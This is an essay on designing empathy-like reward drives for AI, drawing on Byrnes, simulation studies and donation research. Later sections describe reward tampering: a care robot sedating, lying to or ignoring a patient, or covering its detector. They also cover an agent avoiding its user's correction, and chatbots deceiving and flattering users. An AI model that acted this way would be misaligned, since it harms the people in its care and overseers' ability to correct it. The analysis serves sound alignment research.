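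In *Notes on technical alignment via human-like social drives*, Byrnes describes a dilemma about when to stop updating an AI from labelled examples. If programmers continue, new technology will eventually create situations where the labels no longer match what the programmers meant. If they stop, the AI's understanding will keep changing until the old lessons no longer mean what they did. He finds both options unacceptable, but leans towards continuing because that is how things work among humans.

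### Agents that already have something similar

Researchers have built simple versions of such drives. *Towards Empathic Deep Q-Learning* (Bussmann, Heinerman and Lehman, 2019) was inspired by the golden rule of treating others as you would like them to treat you. In one experiment, a robot and a cat share a small grid. The robot earns 1 point for every step it stays in working order, up to 500. When the two collide, whichever was above or to the right harms the other. A harmed cat disappears, which removes the robot's only source of danger, so an ordinary learner has an incentive to run it over.

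The empathic robot also estimates how good its own prospects would be if it and the cat swapped places. It then takes a weighted average of the two values, where a selfishness setting between 0 and 1 is the weight on its actual prospects. For example, running the cat over might be worth 120 from the robot's place and 0 from the cat's, while sparing it is worth 100 from both. With selfishness at 0.5, running the cat over scores 60 and sparing it scores 100. Running it over scores higher only if selfishness exceeds about 0.83.

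The real robots behaved roughly as expected from this arithmetic. The less selfish ones harmed the cat less often. They also learned more slowly and survived for fewer steps on average, though they eventually found ways to survive without harming it. The drive used no distress cue. The robots learned that collisions were bad for themselves and assumed that they were bad for the cat. This makes the drive closer to the belief-based formula, but the program gave the robots the cat's location even when the cat was out of view.

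*Autonomous Alignment with Human Value on Altruism through Considerate Self-imagination* (2025) later tested this approach in grids containing vats that the agent could smash and, in some cases, a trapped human it could rescue. The empathic agent smashed vats to reach its target faster, since a vat has no perspective for it to imagine. It also performed poorly at rescuing the human when that required a detour.

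In *Homeostatic Coupling for Prosocial Behavior*, Yoshida and Man (2025) asked whether knowing about someone's need is enough to produce help. They contrasted cognitive empathy, in which an agent can observe a partner's internal state, with affective empathy, in which the partner's state affects the agent's own drive. They drew on a proposal for artificial empathy in *Preventing antisocial robots* (Christov-Moore et al., 2023), which Man co-wrote. In the simplest task, two agents are each either fed or hungry. Only the agent called the Possessor has food, and at every step it either eats or passes food to its partner. A fed agent that doesn't eat has a 10% chance of becoming hungry.

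A hungry state counts as about 3.0 units of discomfort and a fed one as about 0.05. Passing food raises a fed Possessor's expected discomfort by 0.3 units, and if only its own discomfort counts, it gains nothing in return. Yoshida and Man then added half of the partner's discomfort to the Possessor's own. With this change, feeding a hungry partner relieves about 1.5 units of the Possessor's discomfort, far more than the 0.3 it risks.

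Possessors that could see their partner's hunger hardly ever helped if their own drive didn't depend on it. Those whose drive did depend on it helped even when they couldn't see the hunger, by passing food often and indiscriminately. Those that had such a drive and could also see the hunger passed food mainly when the partner needed it. But in these runs the simulator fed the partner's true energy level into the Possessor's drive. Engineers can't measure a person's welfare that directly, so the result shows what such a drive could do if they could.

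Yoshida and Man therefore ran a harder version in which the Possessor could see only its partner's outward expression, a set of five numbers that depended on the partner's energy level. It learned to decode these by practising on its own expressions, which followed the same rule. The table gives the average number of steps that both agents survived in a task where the Possessor had to carry food across a small grid.

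| What the Possessor had | With a trained decoder | With an untrained decoder |
|---|---|---|
| Knowledge of the partner's decoded state only | 342 | 295 |
| A stake in the partner's decoded state only | 2,147 | 1,628 |
| Both | 2,812 | 1,182 |

A partner that starts at the ideal energy level and never eats lasts about 333 steps in this task, so knowledge alone made almost no difference to survival. The right-hand column is harder to interpret. An untrained decoder's output has no reliable relation to the partner's hunger, yet tying the Possessor's reward to that output still kept the partner alive much longer. The results varied widely between runs, and Yoshida and Man don't have a full explanation. At the least, the longer survival means that helpful behaviour is weak evidence that an agent's reward tracks the welfare of the one it helps.

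By the definitions used here, this last drive is signal-triggered, because the Possessor computes its partner's discomfort from the partner's expression. It works well because a fixed rule generates that expression from the partner's energy level, so the partner can't hide hunger or fake it.

*Self-Referenced Social Preferences* (2026) describes agents that don't need expressions. During training, each agent sees what happens to the others but receives only its own reward. It learns which events bring it reward, such as eating an apple, and uses that to estimate what the same events are worth to the others. This suits groups in which everyone gets the same reward for the same things. When rewards differ, the agent still estimates what it would get in the other's place, so an agent that likes apples would overestimate what an apple is worth to someone who can't eat them. *Empathy Modeling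 in Active Inference Agents for Perspective-Taking and Alignment* (2026) is also a simulation with no human participants. None of these experiments required an agent to judge the welfare of a real person.

### What psychopathy adds to the design question

In the signal-triggered formula, an agent can fail to react to someone's suffering because k is small or because C is small. In Blair's theory of psychopathy, the problem is mainly a small k, so Sam hears Mia crying but is little bothered by it. Byrnes similarly thinks that sociopaths have very weak Approval Reward and Sympathy Reward, and he notes in *Symbol grounding & human social instincts* that the desire to be liked seems almost absent in some psychopaths. The worry about an artificial agent is a small C, because even if an engineer sets k very high, the agent will receive no punishment for a harm that its detector doesn't register.

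The worry that such an agent would neglect people who suffer silently rests on the drive's formula, not on the clinical findings, which come from people who react too little to distress in front of them. The dispute over whether the recognition deficit is selective therefore has little bearing on the design. A robot whose only social reward came from ending crying would get no social reward for helping someone who didn't cry, even if people high in psychopathy had equal trouble recognizing all six emotions.

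The difference between recognising distress and caring about it does carry over to artificial agents. Adults high in psychopathic traits often name expressions about as well as other people but report feeling less, and Yoshida and Man's Possessors, which are simulated agents, could observe a partner's hunger and let it starve. The simulation shows the difference more clearly because the experimenters controlled exactly what each agent knew and what it had a stake in. Giving a robot excellent emotion recognition therefore does not in itself give it a reason to help.

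Blair's account of learning also applies to an artificial agent that learns by the same rule, whether or not children do. Sam kept pushing because his aversion had a ceiling of 2. If the agent's detector misses a certain kind of harm altogether, the ceiling for that harm is 0, and no amount of experience will raise it. This doesn't hold for an agent that also learns from instruction or from reasoning about consequences.

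The closest clinical parallel to the design worry is Dadds's work on boys who took in too few cues because they looked too little at other people's eyes. An artificial agent could have the same problem if nothing made it look at people, and Byrnes suggests that an AI should find paying attention to people rewarding in itself. But Dadds measured recognition, not concern. People who are not high in psychopathy are a better comparison for a drive that works but receives too few cues, because their sympathy is intact and they can still fail to respond to a victim they never see.

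## Would such a drive ignore harms that give no signal?

On its own, a drive triggered by distress signals would ignore every harm that produces none. The agent might still avoid some of those harms for other reasons, for example because an engineer also penalised it for breaking the law. But harms without distress signals are common and varied.

### Seven kinds of harm without a usable cue

A drive triggered by distress signals could miss harm to people its sensors don't reach. For example, a program that plans delivery routes might save a warehouse money by leaving the drivers no time to eat. Its only sensors are in the warehouse, so it would not detect the drivers' complaints to one another on the road.

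**The victim doesn't know yet.** The pension client from the earlier examples may cry when she opens her statement two years from now. The adviser won't see it, and a learning rule that punishes whatever has just happened would not connect her tears to a transfer he made two years earlier.

**Some victims can't be identified.** Suppose a factory switches to a dirtier fuel, and asthma attacks in the city rise from 1,000 a month to 1,020. All 1,020 patients show distress by gasping for breath, but nobody can tell which twenty attacks the fuel caused.

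**The victim hides it.** A waitress smiles while a customer insults her because she needs the tip.

Some victims can't show distress. Someone with facial paralysis can't frown, and a premature baby with a breathing tube cries without making a sound. A patient whose muscle relaxant works but whose anaesthetic fails is awake during surgery and can't move. If the anaesthetic works but the surgeon removes the wrong kidney, the patient is harmed but has no pain to show at the time.

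**Some victims show distress in unfamiliar ways.** For example, a man with advanced dementia and a toothache might shove the carer who brings his breakfast. A detector trained on the faces of healthy adults would probably classify his expression as anger.

**The victim is content but worse off.** Byrnes's two examples in *Social drives 1* are slipping a hypothetical magical antidepressant into an unhappy person's drink against his wishes, and forcing someone into an Experience Machine, an imaginary device that replaces a person's life with pleasant illusions. He thinks sympathy gives people some motivation to do both, but that Approval Reward usually outweighs it. Anyone who thinks only feelings matter will again disagree that these people are worse off.

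Better sensors would help with some of these cases. Cameras in the vans would show the drivers' exhaustion, and more varied training data might help a detector recognize pain in people with dementia. But no sensor can find distress in the kidney patient during the operation or in the man with the drugged drink, because they feel none.

### Why a better optimiser can do more hidden harm

An agent that seeks the highest score does more damage than one that ignores hidden harms at random, because hidden harms lower its score less. Suppose a drive subtracts the full harm of an act from the agent's score when the detector picks up the victim's distress, and nothing otherwise. The table compares two acts by their average score, with gain and harm in the same invented units.

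| | Gain | Harm | How often the detector picks up the harm | Average score | True value |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Act A | 10 | 8 | 90% | 10 − 7.2 = 2.8 | 2 |
| Act B | 11 | 100 | 2% | 11 − 2 = 9 | −89 |

The agent prefers B, which is slightly more profitable than A but does more than twelve times as much harm. It would prefer A only if the detector picked up B's harm more than 8.2% of the time.

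Making the drive stronger doesn't solve the problem, because the extra strength mostly penalises harms that the detector already catches. If each detected harm counts double, A scores −4.4 and B scores 7, so B's lead grows. B's score falls below zero only when the drive is more than 5.5 times its original strength. At six times, the agent refuses B, but it also refuses a worthwhile act that earns 10 and does a visible harm of 2.

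A more capable agent makes matters worse because it can compare more plans. Suppose every plan open to it earns 10 and does a harm of 100, which counts against the plan only if detected. Suppose also that the plans' chances of detection are spread evenly from 0% to 100%. Only plans with a detection rate below 10% then have an expected score above zero. An agent that considers one plan has a 10% chance of finding such a plan, and otherwise it does nothing. With ten plans, the chance is 65%, and with fifty it is 99.5%. The more capable agent finds these plans by choosing the highest score, without needing to know the detector's weaknesses or intend to hide anything.

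The example assumes that the size of a harm doesn't affect how visible it is. In practice, large harms usually attract more attention, since a hundred crying people are easier to notice than one. That would make cases like B rarer, but some harms, like the factory's, are large because they affect many people slightly.

### Five ways for sympathy to fail

Byrnes lists five ways Sympathy Reward can fail to trigger when someone is suffering. His version of the drive responds to beliefs as well as to what a person sees, so some of these failures would affect any social drive. Others are worse when the drive depends on a narrow set of cues.

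| Why sympathy doesn't trigger | Example | Is it specific to narrow cues? |
|---|---|---|
| The observer isn't paying attention to the person | Tom is reading a message when Mia falls | Partly. A belief-based drive can still respond later, when Tom hears about it |
| The observer is paying attention but doesn't register a person | Tom notices a man's deformity and not his face | Partly. Any drive needs a way to decide who counts, but narrow cues make it depend on appearance |
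| The observer sees the person as an enemy | Tom is pleased that a rival is in trouble | No |
| The observer sees the person as unimportant | Tom cares more about his boss's mood than a cleaner's | No. This concerns the strength of the drive |
| The observer thinks the person is doing well | Mia jokes about her debts | Mostly. A cheerful face is all the drive has to go on |

The last failure also affects people, but they can correct it. If a friend tells Tom that Mia can't pay her rent, he feels sorry for her as soon as he believes it. A robot with a signal-triggered drive could predict that Mia would be evicted, but its drive would not respond until she cried in front of it.

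People can also correct their sense of who matters. In *Notes on technical alignment via human-like social drives*, Byrnes says that the brain's built-in person detectors reliably lead people to care about family members and not about bacteria, with many creatures in between. Some people care about the feelings of flies, and someone who thinks of bees as automatons may change his mind after reading a blog post. Byrnes worries that an artificial agent could become as indifferent to people as most people are to bacteria. An agent with a belief-based drive could also become indifferent to people, but a detector for human crying would exclude anything that doesn't cry like a human, regardless of what the agent had read.

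An ordinary safety test might not reveal these problems. Byrnes observes that if Alice doesn't know Bob is suffering, her failure to help him is no evidence about how sympathetic she is. People therefore judge someone's sympathy by how they act around a person who is suffering. If a company tested its robot that way, with visibly upset volunteers, a signal-triggered robot and a belief-based one could behave identically. To distinguish them, the testers would have to tell the robot about someone whose distress it couldn't see or hear.

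### Do people neglect victims they can't see?

People have social drives and respond to cues, so their behaviour partly tests whether such a drive would ignore harms that give no signal. In the 1960s the economist Thomas Schelling noted that societies spend far more to save a known person in danger than to prevent deaths among people nobody can name yet. Psychologists use the term "identifiable victim effect" for the tendency to give more to a specific person than to a statistical group.

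In the best-known experiment, reported in *Sympathy and callousness* (2006), Small, Loewenstein and Slovic paid 121 people at a Pennsylvania university five dollars each to complete an unrelated survey. They then gave each person a letter inviting them to donate some of the money to Save the Children. One version showed a little girl and briefly described her, and the other gave facts about hunger in Africa. Before the letter, half the participants read a short lesson explaining that people react more strongly to specific individuals than to statistics.

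| Average gift | Facts about hunger | Picture and story of one girl |
|---|---|---|
| No lesson | $1.17 | $2.83 |
| Lesson about the effect | $1.26 | $1.36 |

People who had not been taught that their concern was uneven gave more than twice as much to the girl as to the statistical victims. Those who had been taught this gave less to the girl but not reliably more to the statistical victims. The lesson made people more consistent by making them less generous, which is a poor precedent for correcting a cue-based drive with information alone.

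The result also shows how people differ from the drive in the formula. Those who saw only facts still gave $1.17 to children they neither saw nor heard, whereas a purely signal-triggered agent would have given nothing. Both letters concerned children thousands of miles away. The experiment varied how vivid the victim was, so it provides little evidence on whether people respond to distress in particular.

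The identifiable victim effect may be small or nonexistent. A 2016 meta-analysis of 41 effects by Lee and Feeley, summarised in Raiyan's *Narrative over Numbers* (2026), found a modest effect for a single identified victim and almost none for identified groups. In *Revisiting and Rethinking the Identifiable Victim Effect*, Maier, Wong and Feldman (2024) repeated Small and colleagues' experiment with a much larger sample and hypothetical donations, and found no effect. They also reanalysed the studies in the 2016 meta-analysis, found signs of publication bias, and estimated the average effect at almost exactly zero.

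Because hypothetical gifts cost nothing, that replication alone might have missed an effect on real ones. But UK Fundraising's *New study screens charitable giving research for findings that actually replicate* (2026) reports that the effect also failed to hold up in field experiments. *Victim identifiability, number of victims, and unit asking in charitable giving* (2024) may explain why the idea has been so persuasive. In its five experiments, identifying a victim reliably increased how much people felt but not how much they gave.

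People more often seem to neglect the number of victims. *The elusive power of the individual victim* (2018) found no difference in donations, volunteering or support for policies between appeals featuring one victim and appeals featuring many. This is evidence against a special sympathy for individuals, but it also means that additional victims did not increase the response. A donor who gives $3 whether one child or eight need help gives about 38 cents per child when there are eight. *Helping one or helping many?* pooled 95 samples with 13,259 people and found that larger groups of victims receive less help.

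In *Compassion for all*, Meier found the opposite on the crowdfunding site GoFundMe, where projects raised more money when the group of victims appeared larger. Visitors to the site see several appeals at once, which makes the numbers easier to compare. The finding suggests that neglect of numbers depends on how people meet the information, though it doesn't show that donations rise in proportion to the number of victims.

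Language models, which learn largely from human writing, can show similar patterns. Raiyan asked 16 of them to divide hypothetical five-dollar budgets in ten experiments with 51,955 trials. The average identifiable victim effect across all the models was d = 0.22, on a scale much like Hedges' g. Some models tuned to follow instructions strongly favoured the identified victim (up to 1.56), while some built for extended reasoning favoured the statistical victims (down to −0.85). The number of victims did not affect how much the models gave.

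Raiyan describes the models' average as about twice the human figure of 0.10, but Lee and Feeley reported that figure as a correlation. A correlation of 0.10 corresponds to a d of about 0.20. The models' average was therefore about the same as the published human one, and larger only if the true human effect is near zero.

Telling the models to think step by step increased the effect from 0.15 to 0.41. Only an instruction to reason as a utilitarian, counting everyone's welfare equally, reliably removed it. The experiment shows that an artificial system can process the number of victims and still not act on it, and that more reasoning doesn't necessarily help. It can't show what a drive triggered by crying would do, because these models have no such drive.

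### When the cue is there but the observer misreads it

Research on pain gives clearer evidence that people help less when they read a cue badly. In *Racial biases, facial trustworthiness, and resting heart rate variability* (2024), medical students recognised pain later in Black faces than in White ones, rated it as less intense, and said they were less likely to offer treatment. The difference remained regardless of how trustworthy the faces looked.

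A difference like this could arise because some people's faces show less pain, rather than because observers judge the same expression differently. *Race and gender biases in assessing pain intensity and medication needs* (2024) tested for that. Chinese observers rated the pain of East Asian people lower than that of others even after the researchers accounted for the facial movements in each image. The observers also expected East Asian people to be less willing to express pain. Someone who believed that should infer more pain from the same grimace, but the observers' ratings were lower.

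The problem also occurs with real patients. *Learning to Unveil* (2026) cites clinical studies in which doctors often underestimated and undertreated Black patients' pain, and others in which doctors' belief that the pain was real was affected by how trustworthy the patient looked. *How Pain-Related Facial Expressions Are Evaluated* (Dildine, Amir and colleagues, 2023) notes that American medical staff underassess pain in women and in racial and ethnic minorities, even though patients can rate their own pain on a scale from 0 to 10. Misread faces are probably not the only cause, since *Learning to Unveil* also mentions stereotypes about how much pain different groups can bear.

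Training a distress detector on human judgments of faces could build these errors into the reward. Suppose a hospital's scheduling agent must leave one of two wards short of a nurse each night. The shortage would cause the same harm, 8, in either ward, but the agent detects distress 90% of the time in the first ward and only 60% of the time in the second, because its training data contained few faces like those of the second ward's patients. The expected punishment is therefore 7.2 for the first ward and 4.8 for the second. A human nurse with the same bias might treat the second ward somewhat worse, but the agent always picks the lower expected punishment, so it leaves the second ward short every night.

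### Can learning carry concern to unseen victims?

The agent might learn from visible victims not to harm unseen ones. As with the hidden spider, that aversion would fade if harming unseen victims brought no punishment, unless the reward itself generalised to those cases. But the agent might never harm an unseen victim, and so never find out that doing so goes unpunished.

Act B shows how easily this protection can be lost. Suppose the agent has learned from visible harms of the same size to expect a punishment of 90 for B. That far outweighs the gain of 11, so the agent avoids B and its aversion stays at 90. But reinforcement learners usually try disfavoured actions now and then, in case they turn out to be better. If each unpunished attempt moves the aversion 30% of the way to zero, six of them reduce it to 10.6, just below the gain, and the agent starts to prefer B. The chance that all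 six go unnoticed is 89%.

Learned concern can therefore protect unseen victims if the agent never experiments with harming them, or if it is still penalized when it believes they have been harmed. An engineer can't easily ensure that an agent never experiments, especially if it meets many variations of an act and some seem worth trying. Penalizing the belief is more promising, but it requires more than a drive triggered by distress signals.

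Human altruism gives this reply some support. Loewenstein and Small, in *The Scarecrow and the Tin Man*, describe sympathy as caring but irrational and deliberation as rational but uncaring. That would explain why the lesson in the donation experiment reduced generosity without spreading it more widely. On their account, reasoning can redirect concern that already exists but can't create it. *Reasoning and empathy are not competing but complementary features of altruism* (2026) provides more encouraging evidence. People with greater empathic ability tended to have more favourable attitudes towards helping others equitably, among both exceptional altruists and ordinary adults. Exceptional altruists with greater empathic ability also gave more to effective charities. These are correlations, so they don't show that empathy with visible victims caused the wider concern.

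Concern for one person can extend to many through a fundraising technique called unit asking. The charity asks a donor how much she would give to help a single child, then how much she would give to help the whole group. In four of the studies in *Victim identifiability, number of victims, and unit asking in charitable giving*, this increased donations, and combining it with different numbers of children made donors more sensitive to how many needed help. The researchers think it probably works independently of emotion, which suggests the donor already has some concern for the other children and mainly needs a reason to count them.

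Whether an agent can learn to recognize a harm that gives no signal also depends on the kind of harm. The warehouse program could learn that drivers without meal breaks are hungry, even if it never sees them, and a surgical robot could learn that an incision hurts a patient who is awake but can't move. Both would be applying what they know about distress to people who show none. But the man with the antidepressant in his drink isn't distressed, and if the drug keeps working he never will be. An agent that learned what is bad for people entirely from distress cues would have seen only harms that people felt, and more such examples would not teach it that he had lost anything.

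## Could the agent satisfy the drive by hiding or altering the signals?

A drive triggered by distress signals rewards whatever makes the signal stop, and helping the person is only one way to do that. Hiding a signal usually takes less work than removing its cause, so an agent with such a drive would often conceal distress unless something else in its design discouraged this. The drive also would not respond to harms that produce no signal.

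Suppose Mia is at home with her broken wrist, and a care robot with a signal-triggered drive looks after her. Her splint has slipped and hurts, so she cries. The robot could refit the splint, but it could also end its punishment in four other ways.

It could look away, for example by going to another room. Mia's pain would continue, but no cue would reach the detector.

The agent could make Mia stop showing distress. It might sedate her, scold her until she learns to cry quietly, or tell her that a doctor is coming when it hasn't called one. Scolding would add fear to her pain. The lie would comfort her for an hour or so, and a sedative would stop her feeling anything, but neither would fix the splint.

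The agent could give a distressed person pleasure against her wishes, for example by putting an opioid in her tea after she has refused one. Her distress signals would then stop because she was no longer distressed, so the agent would count this as a success even if it could read her feelings perfectly.

It could interfere with the detector, by taping over the microphone or by changing the code that turns the microphone's signal into a punishment.

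The formula −k × C gives its best score, 0, whether Mia is contented, Mia is unconscious or the house is empty. A drive that only penalizes distress therefore gives the robot no reason to want anyone there.

### What concealment costs

The table gives invented costs for the robot's options, in the same units as its punishment.

| Option | Cost of acting | Punishment from the cue | Total cost |
|---|---|---|---|
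| Do nothing | 0 | 10 | 10 |
| Refit the splint | 6 | 0 | 6 |
| Conceal the distress | 1 | 0 | 1 |

With these penalties, the robot conceals the distress, and no change in the drive's strength would make it help. If the penalty for unrelieved distress were 100, the robot would still conceal it, because concealment has a penalty of 1 and refitting the splint has a penalty of 6. If the penalty for unrelieved distress were less than 1, the robot would do nothing.

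That result assumes that concealment works completely. Suppose a sedative only partly quiets Mia's whimpering. With the original punishment of 10, refitting the splint becomes the better option for the robot once more than half of the distress cue remains. A stronger drive does help here, because with a punishment of 100 the robot would refit the splint if more than 5% of the cue remained.

How long concealment lasts also matters. If sedating Mia subtracts 1 from the robot's reward each hour and refitting the splint subtracts 6 once, sedation subtracts less in total for the first five hours. A robot that plans a day ahead would refit the splint, whereas one that plans an hour ahead would sedate Mia every hour and lose 24 over the day. But taping over the microphone subtracts 1 once and prevents every later punishment, so a robot that plans further ahead has more reason to do it.

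An engineer could penalize the robot for concealing distress. A penalty above 5 would be enough if she always detected the concealment, but it would have to exceed 10 if she detected it half the time, and 250 if she detected it one time in fifty. Applying the penalty also requires a second detector, which the robot has the same reason to defeat.

### Turning away from suffering

Byrnes thinks human sympathy has the same weakness. He argues in *Social drives 1* that people can escape the unpleasantness of a friend's suffering either by relieving the suffering or by stopping their sympathy from triggering. The simplest way to stop it is to look elsewhere and think about something else, though any of the five failures of sympathy described earlier would work. These failures can happen by accident, but sympathy also gives people a motive to cause them.

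Byrnes asks why anyone ever pays attention to a suffering friend. He suggests that people enjoy thinking of themselves as compassionate, that anxiety draws their attention back to the problem, and that love and a general drive to interact with others keep them close. These are guesses about human psychology, and none of these motives is part of sympathy itself, so a robot given only sympathy would lack them all.

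The drive gives the robot an incentive to look away from Mia. Suppose she cries a tenth of the time and the robot gets −10 whenever it looks and sees her crying. Each look then gives it −1 on average, and since the drive's reward is never positive, the robot does best by never looking. Byrnes's idea of making attention to people rewarding helps only if the reward is large. With a bonus of 2 per look, checking on Mia would be worth 1 on average, but if the robot found her crying, it would get 2 − 10 = −8 and leave. The bonus would have to exceed 10 to keep it in the room. The robot would still gain 10 by relieving her distress, so the bonus wouldn't weaken its motive to help, but it could also gain that 10 by sedating her.

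People often turn away from other people's feelings when they have the choice. Cameron, Hutcherson and colleagues (2019), in *Empathy Is Hard Work*, had online participants choose repeatedly between two decks of cards. In most of the experiments, both decks led to a photograph of a stranger, such as a child refugee. One deck came with instructions to feel what the person felt, and the other with instructions to describe external features such as age and gender. Neither choice required participants to help anyone. Across eleven studies with 1,204 people, participants chose empathy about 36% of the time, and less often as the task went on.

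These results fit Byrnes's claim that people look away, but they don't fit his explanation very well. If people avoid empathy because sharing distress is unpleasant, they should be willing to share the feelings of someone who is smiling. In one of the studies, participants chose empathy for 34% of the happy faces and 35% of the angry ones. They rated empathy as harder work than the alternative and thought they were worse at it. The avoidance disappeared among participants who were told they were better than 95% of people at empathising. They chose empathy 48% and 51% of the time in two experiments, against 22% and 33% among those told they were average. Cameron and colleagues conclude that people avoid empathy because it takes mental effort.

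Byrnes could reply that a stranger's photograph evokes so little sympathy that effort determines what people choose. Cameron and colleagues cite earlier research in which people avoided situations that would evoke empathy when they expected distress or expense. In a supplementary study that described good and bad events in words, participants preferred empathy, so the avoidance isn't universal. But it may extend to compassion. Neuroscience News' *People Often Avoid Feeling Compassion for Others* reports follow-up work by the same group in which people were often unwilling to feel compassion and found it mentally taxing.

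An artificial agent may not find empathising any harder than other computations, so we can't infer much about its behaviour from the finding about effort. The studies are more useful for showing that people decide whether to take in a cue at all, and that small disincentives affect the decision. In one study, participants wanted an average of 39 hypothetical cents more to take a turn at empathy. The robot's disincentive is its punishment, which it receives only when it looks.

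### Pleasure against people's wishes

The agent also gets Sympathy Reward when other people are happy, which creates a different problem. In *Notes on technical alignment via human-like social drives*, Byrnes argues that a very powerful AI with no other motive would look for the most efficient way to produce pleasure, which he imagines as "strapping everyone to tables on heroin drips". It might also kill everyone and fill the universe with matter arranged to feel as much pleasure as possible.

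Under the belief-based formula, k × E, the robot can still gain reward after it has relieved Mia's distress. Suppose k is 10 and her welfare is −0.8 with the slipped splint, 0.3 when she is content, and 1 when she is drugged into euphoria. Refitting the splint raises the robot's reward from −8 to 3, a gain of 11. Drugging her instead raises it to 10, a gain of 18, and drugging her after refitting the splint would still add 7. The robot's estimate of her feelings is accurate throughout, so better sensors would not change this.

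An engineer could cap the reward at the level for ordinary contentment. The robot would then have no reason to make Mia euphoric, but the splint would earn the same reward as a mild dose of the drug, so it would choose whichever took less effort.

Some hedonists would accept the heroin drips if they maximised pleasure. Byrnes rejects that future because he wants people to be able to keep living normal lives if they wish, and he expects most people to agree. In humans, Approval Reward usually restrains Sympathy Reward's pull toward such outcomes, so he looks for a balance between the two. He argues that a strong enough Sympathy Reward would override everything else and a weak enough one would do nothing, so some strength in between should matter without taking over. He says he doesn't know what that strength is.

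The balance might also shift over time. In a dialogue Byrnes writes, a pessimist worries that an AI that wanted both maximum pleasure and respect for social norms could unintentionally nudge the norms towards accepting forced pleasure. An optimist replies that an AI that cared about norms and could plan would notice the pattern and object to it. Human societies usually don't, because nobody steers them. Byrnes concludes that the failure is possible but not inevitable. The optimist's reply holds only if the AI cares about how norms change as well as what they currently forbid, and Byrnes offers no way to guarantee that.

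### When an agent can write its own observations

Interfering with the detector is a form of reward tampering, which means raising one's reward by interfering with how it is measured, without achieving what it was meant to measure. The earliest experiments that researchers cite used rats that could press a lever to activate an electrode in the brain's pleasure centre. The rats pressed the lever instead of eating.

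In *Delusion, Survival, and Intelligent Agents* (2011), Ring and Orseau studied mathematically which of four ideal agents would use a "delusion box", which lets an agent rewrite its observations before it receives them. These agents consider every environment a program could describe, which takes too much computation for any real computer.

The reinforcement learner uses the box to set its reward permanently to 1, the maximum. Suppose it estimates a probability P that the box exists and averages a reward of r without the box. Its expected reward is at least P if it tries the box, and at most P × r + (1 − P) if it ignores the box, assuming a reward of 1 whenever there is no box. The agent therefore starts using the box at the latest when P exceeds 1 / (2 − r). This threshold is 67% if the agent averages 0.5 without the box, and 91% if it averages 0.9. An agent that already earns a high reward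 needs stronger evidence that the box exists, but it still uses the box once it has that evidence.

An agent with a fixed goal also uses the box, to produce observations that look like success. An agent built to predict its observations correctly uses it to make them predictable. The agent that seeks knowledge doesn't use the box consistently, because it learns nothing from observations it has written itself.

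The reinforcement learner needs to falsify only the reward and can leave its other observations intact. A care robot that did this could see that Mia was crying and still record a perfect score. The knowledge seeker would want an accurate view of Mia, but that would give it no reason to help her. Similarly, Yoshida and Man's simulated agents had no reason to help a hungry partner when they could see its hunger but were not affected by it.

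Ring and Orseau then let the environment alter the agent's code. In a simplified case, the best reinforcement learner with a delusion box behaves exactly like an agent whose only aim is to keep its own code intact, because its reward is already at the maximum and only a change to itself could lower it. An engineer who came to take the tape off the robot's microphone would pose that kind of threat.

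These results show what follows if an agent maximises reward and knows how to tamper with it. They don't estimate how likely a real robot is to become such an agent.

### Judging plans by the present reward function

*Reward Tampering Problems and Solutions in Reinforcement Learning* (Everitt, Hutter and colleagues, 2019) distinguishes two kinds of tampering. An agent can alter its reward function, such as the code that converts the sound of crying into a punishment, or that function's inputs, for example by taping over the microphone.

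The remedy for an agent changing its own reward function comes from the computer scientist Jürgen Schmidhuber, who was designing programs that could rewrite any part of themselves. Before acting, the agent simulates what would happen under each plan and scores the result with its current reward function, even if the plan would change that function.

Suppose the robot considers changing its code so that crying no longer counts, which has a penalty of 1. An ordinary reward maximiser expects no more punishment afterwards, so the plan's total penalty is 1. Under the remedy, the robot uses its present function to evaluate the simulated future, where Mia is still crying, and this adds a penalty of 10. The total is then 11, so refitting the splint, with a penalty of 6, is better. The robot has no motive to change its code, so nobody has to guard the code or punish tampering.

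The remedy does not cover most of the other routes.

| What the robot does | What it changes | Does the remedy prevent it? |
|---|---|---|
| Leaves the room | What the detector receives | No |
| Sedates Mia, scolds her or lies to her | How Mia behaves | No |
| Drugs her into euphoria | How Mia feels | No |
| Tapes over the microphone | What the detector receives | No |
| Rewrites the scoring code | The reward function | Yes |

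The present function still scores only the signals that reach it. In a simulated future where the microphone is taped over, it receives silence and assigns no penalty. Ring and Orseau make the same point in a footnote, where they say that Schmidhuber's self-rewriting program would still use the delusion box.

To prevent tampering with inputs, Everitt and colleagues recommend researcher Bill Hibbard's idea of having the reward function score the agent's beliefs about the world instead of its raw observations. With this kind of belief-based drive, the robot would not reduce its punishment by taping over the microphone. The approach works only if the reward function interprets the beliefs correctly and the agent's observations sometimes reveal the truth.

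Tampering with inputs is also hard to define. A robot's view of a room changes whenever it turns its head, so Everitt and colleagues count a change as tampering only if it goes beyond the range the designer intended. Whether leaving Mia's room counts as tampering therefore depends on whether the designer meant the robot to be free to leave.

An agent that judges plans by its current reward function can also resist correction. Everitt and colleagues show this in a small grid world where the designer wants the agent to collect diamonds. The initial reward function mistakenly rewards collecting rocks, and a visit to the user's square would correct it. An agent that foresees how the correction would change its later behaviour avoids the user and collects rocks, because the corrected behaviour would score lower on its current function. A hospital robot whose detector underrated the pain of one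 ward's patients would have a similar reason to avoid the engineer who came to retrain it.

The alternative is an agent that plans as if its current reward function will govern all its future actions, though that function may change. This agent sees no loss in visiting the user and no gain in avoiding him. In the grid world, it ends up with the right reward function and collects diamonds. But it also makes no effort to protect a good reward function from accidental damage. Everitt and colleagues leave the designer to decide whether protection from accidents or openness to correction matters more.

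Neither version helps if the reward function is wrong. When the robot sedates Mia, the code is intact, the microphone works and the room really is quiet, so the robot has done what the function rewards. Everitt and colleagues treat this as a separate problem that their methods don't solve.

### Systems trained to please people

The closest real evidence comes from chatbots, because companies train them partly on people's approval. Byrnes predicts that this training encourages an AI to want people to be pleased with its answers, so it will try to please and convince them whether or not the answers are right. He also thinks seeming honest is easier to learn than being honest, because people react immediately to how honest an answer seems.

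*On Targeted Manipulation and Deception when Optimizing LLMs for User Feedback* (Williams, Carroll and colleagues, 2024) reports behaviour of this kind in language models trained on feedback from simulated users. The models learned to manipulate the users. In one setting, a model learned to tell users that a booking had succeeded when it had failed, because the users gave their ratings before they could find out. When only about 2% of users were easy to manipulate, the models learned to recognise those users and behaved normally with the rest. Extra safety training reduced the problem in some settings but produced subtler manipulation in others.

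The false booking closely resembles the robot's lie about the doctor. In both cases, the person gives a good signal at first and learns the truth after the score has been recorded.

A milder version occurred in a real product. In April 2025, OpenAI withdrew an update to GPT-4o within days because the model flattered users and endorsed whatever they said. OpenAI later said the update had added a reward based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings, and that it believed this and other changes had weakened the reward that had kept flattery in check.

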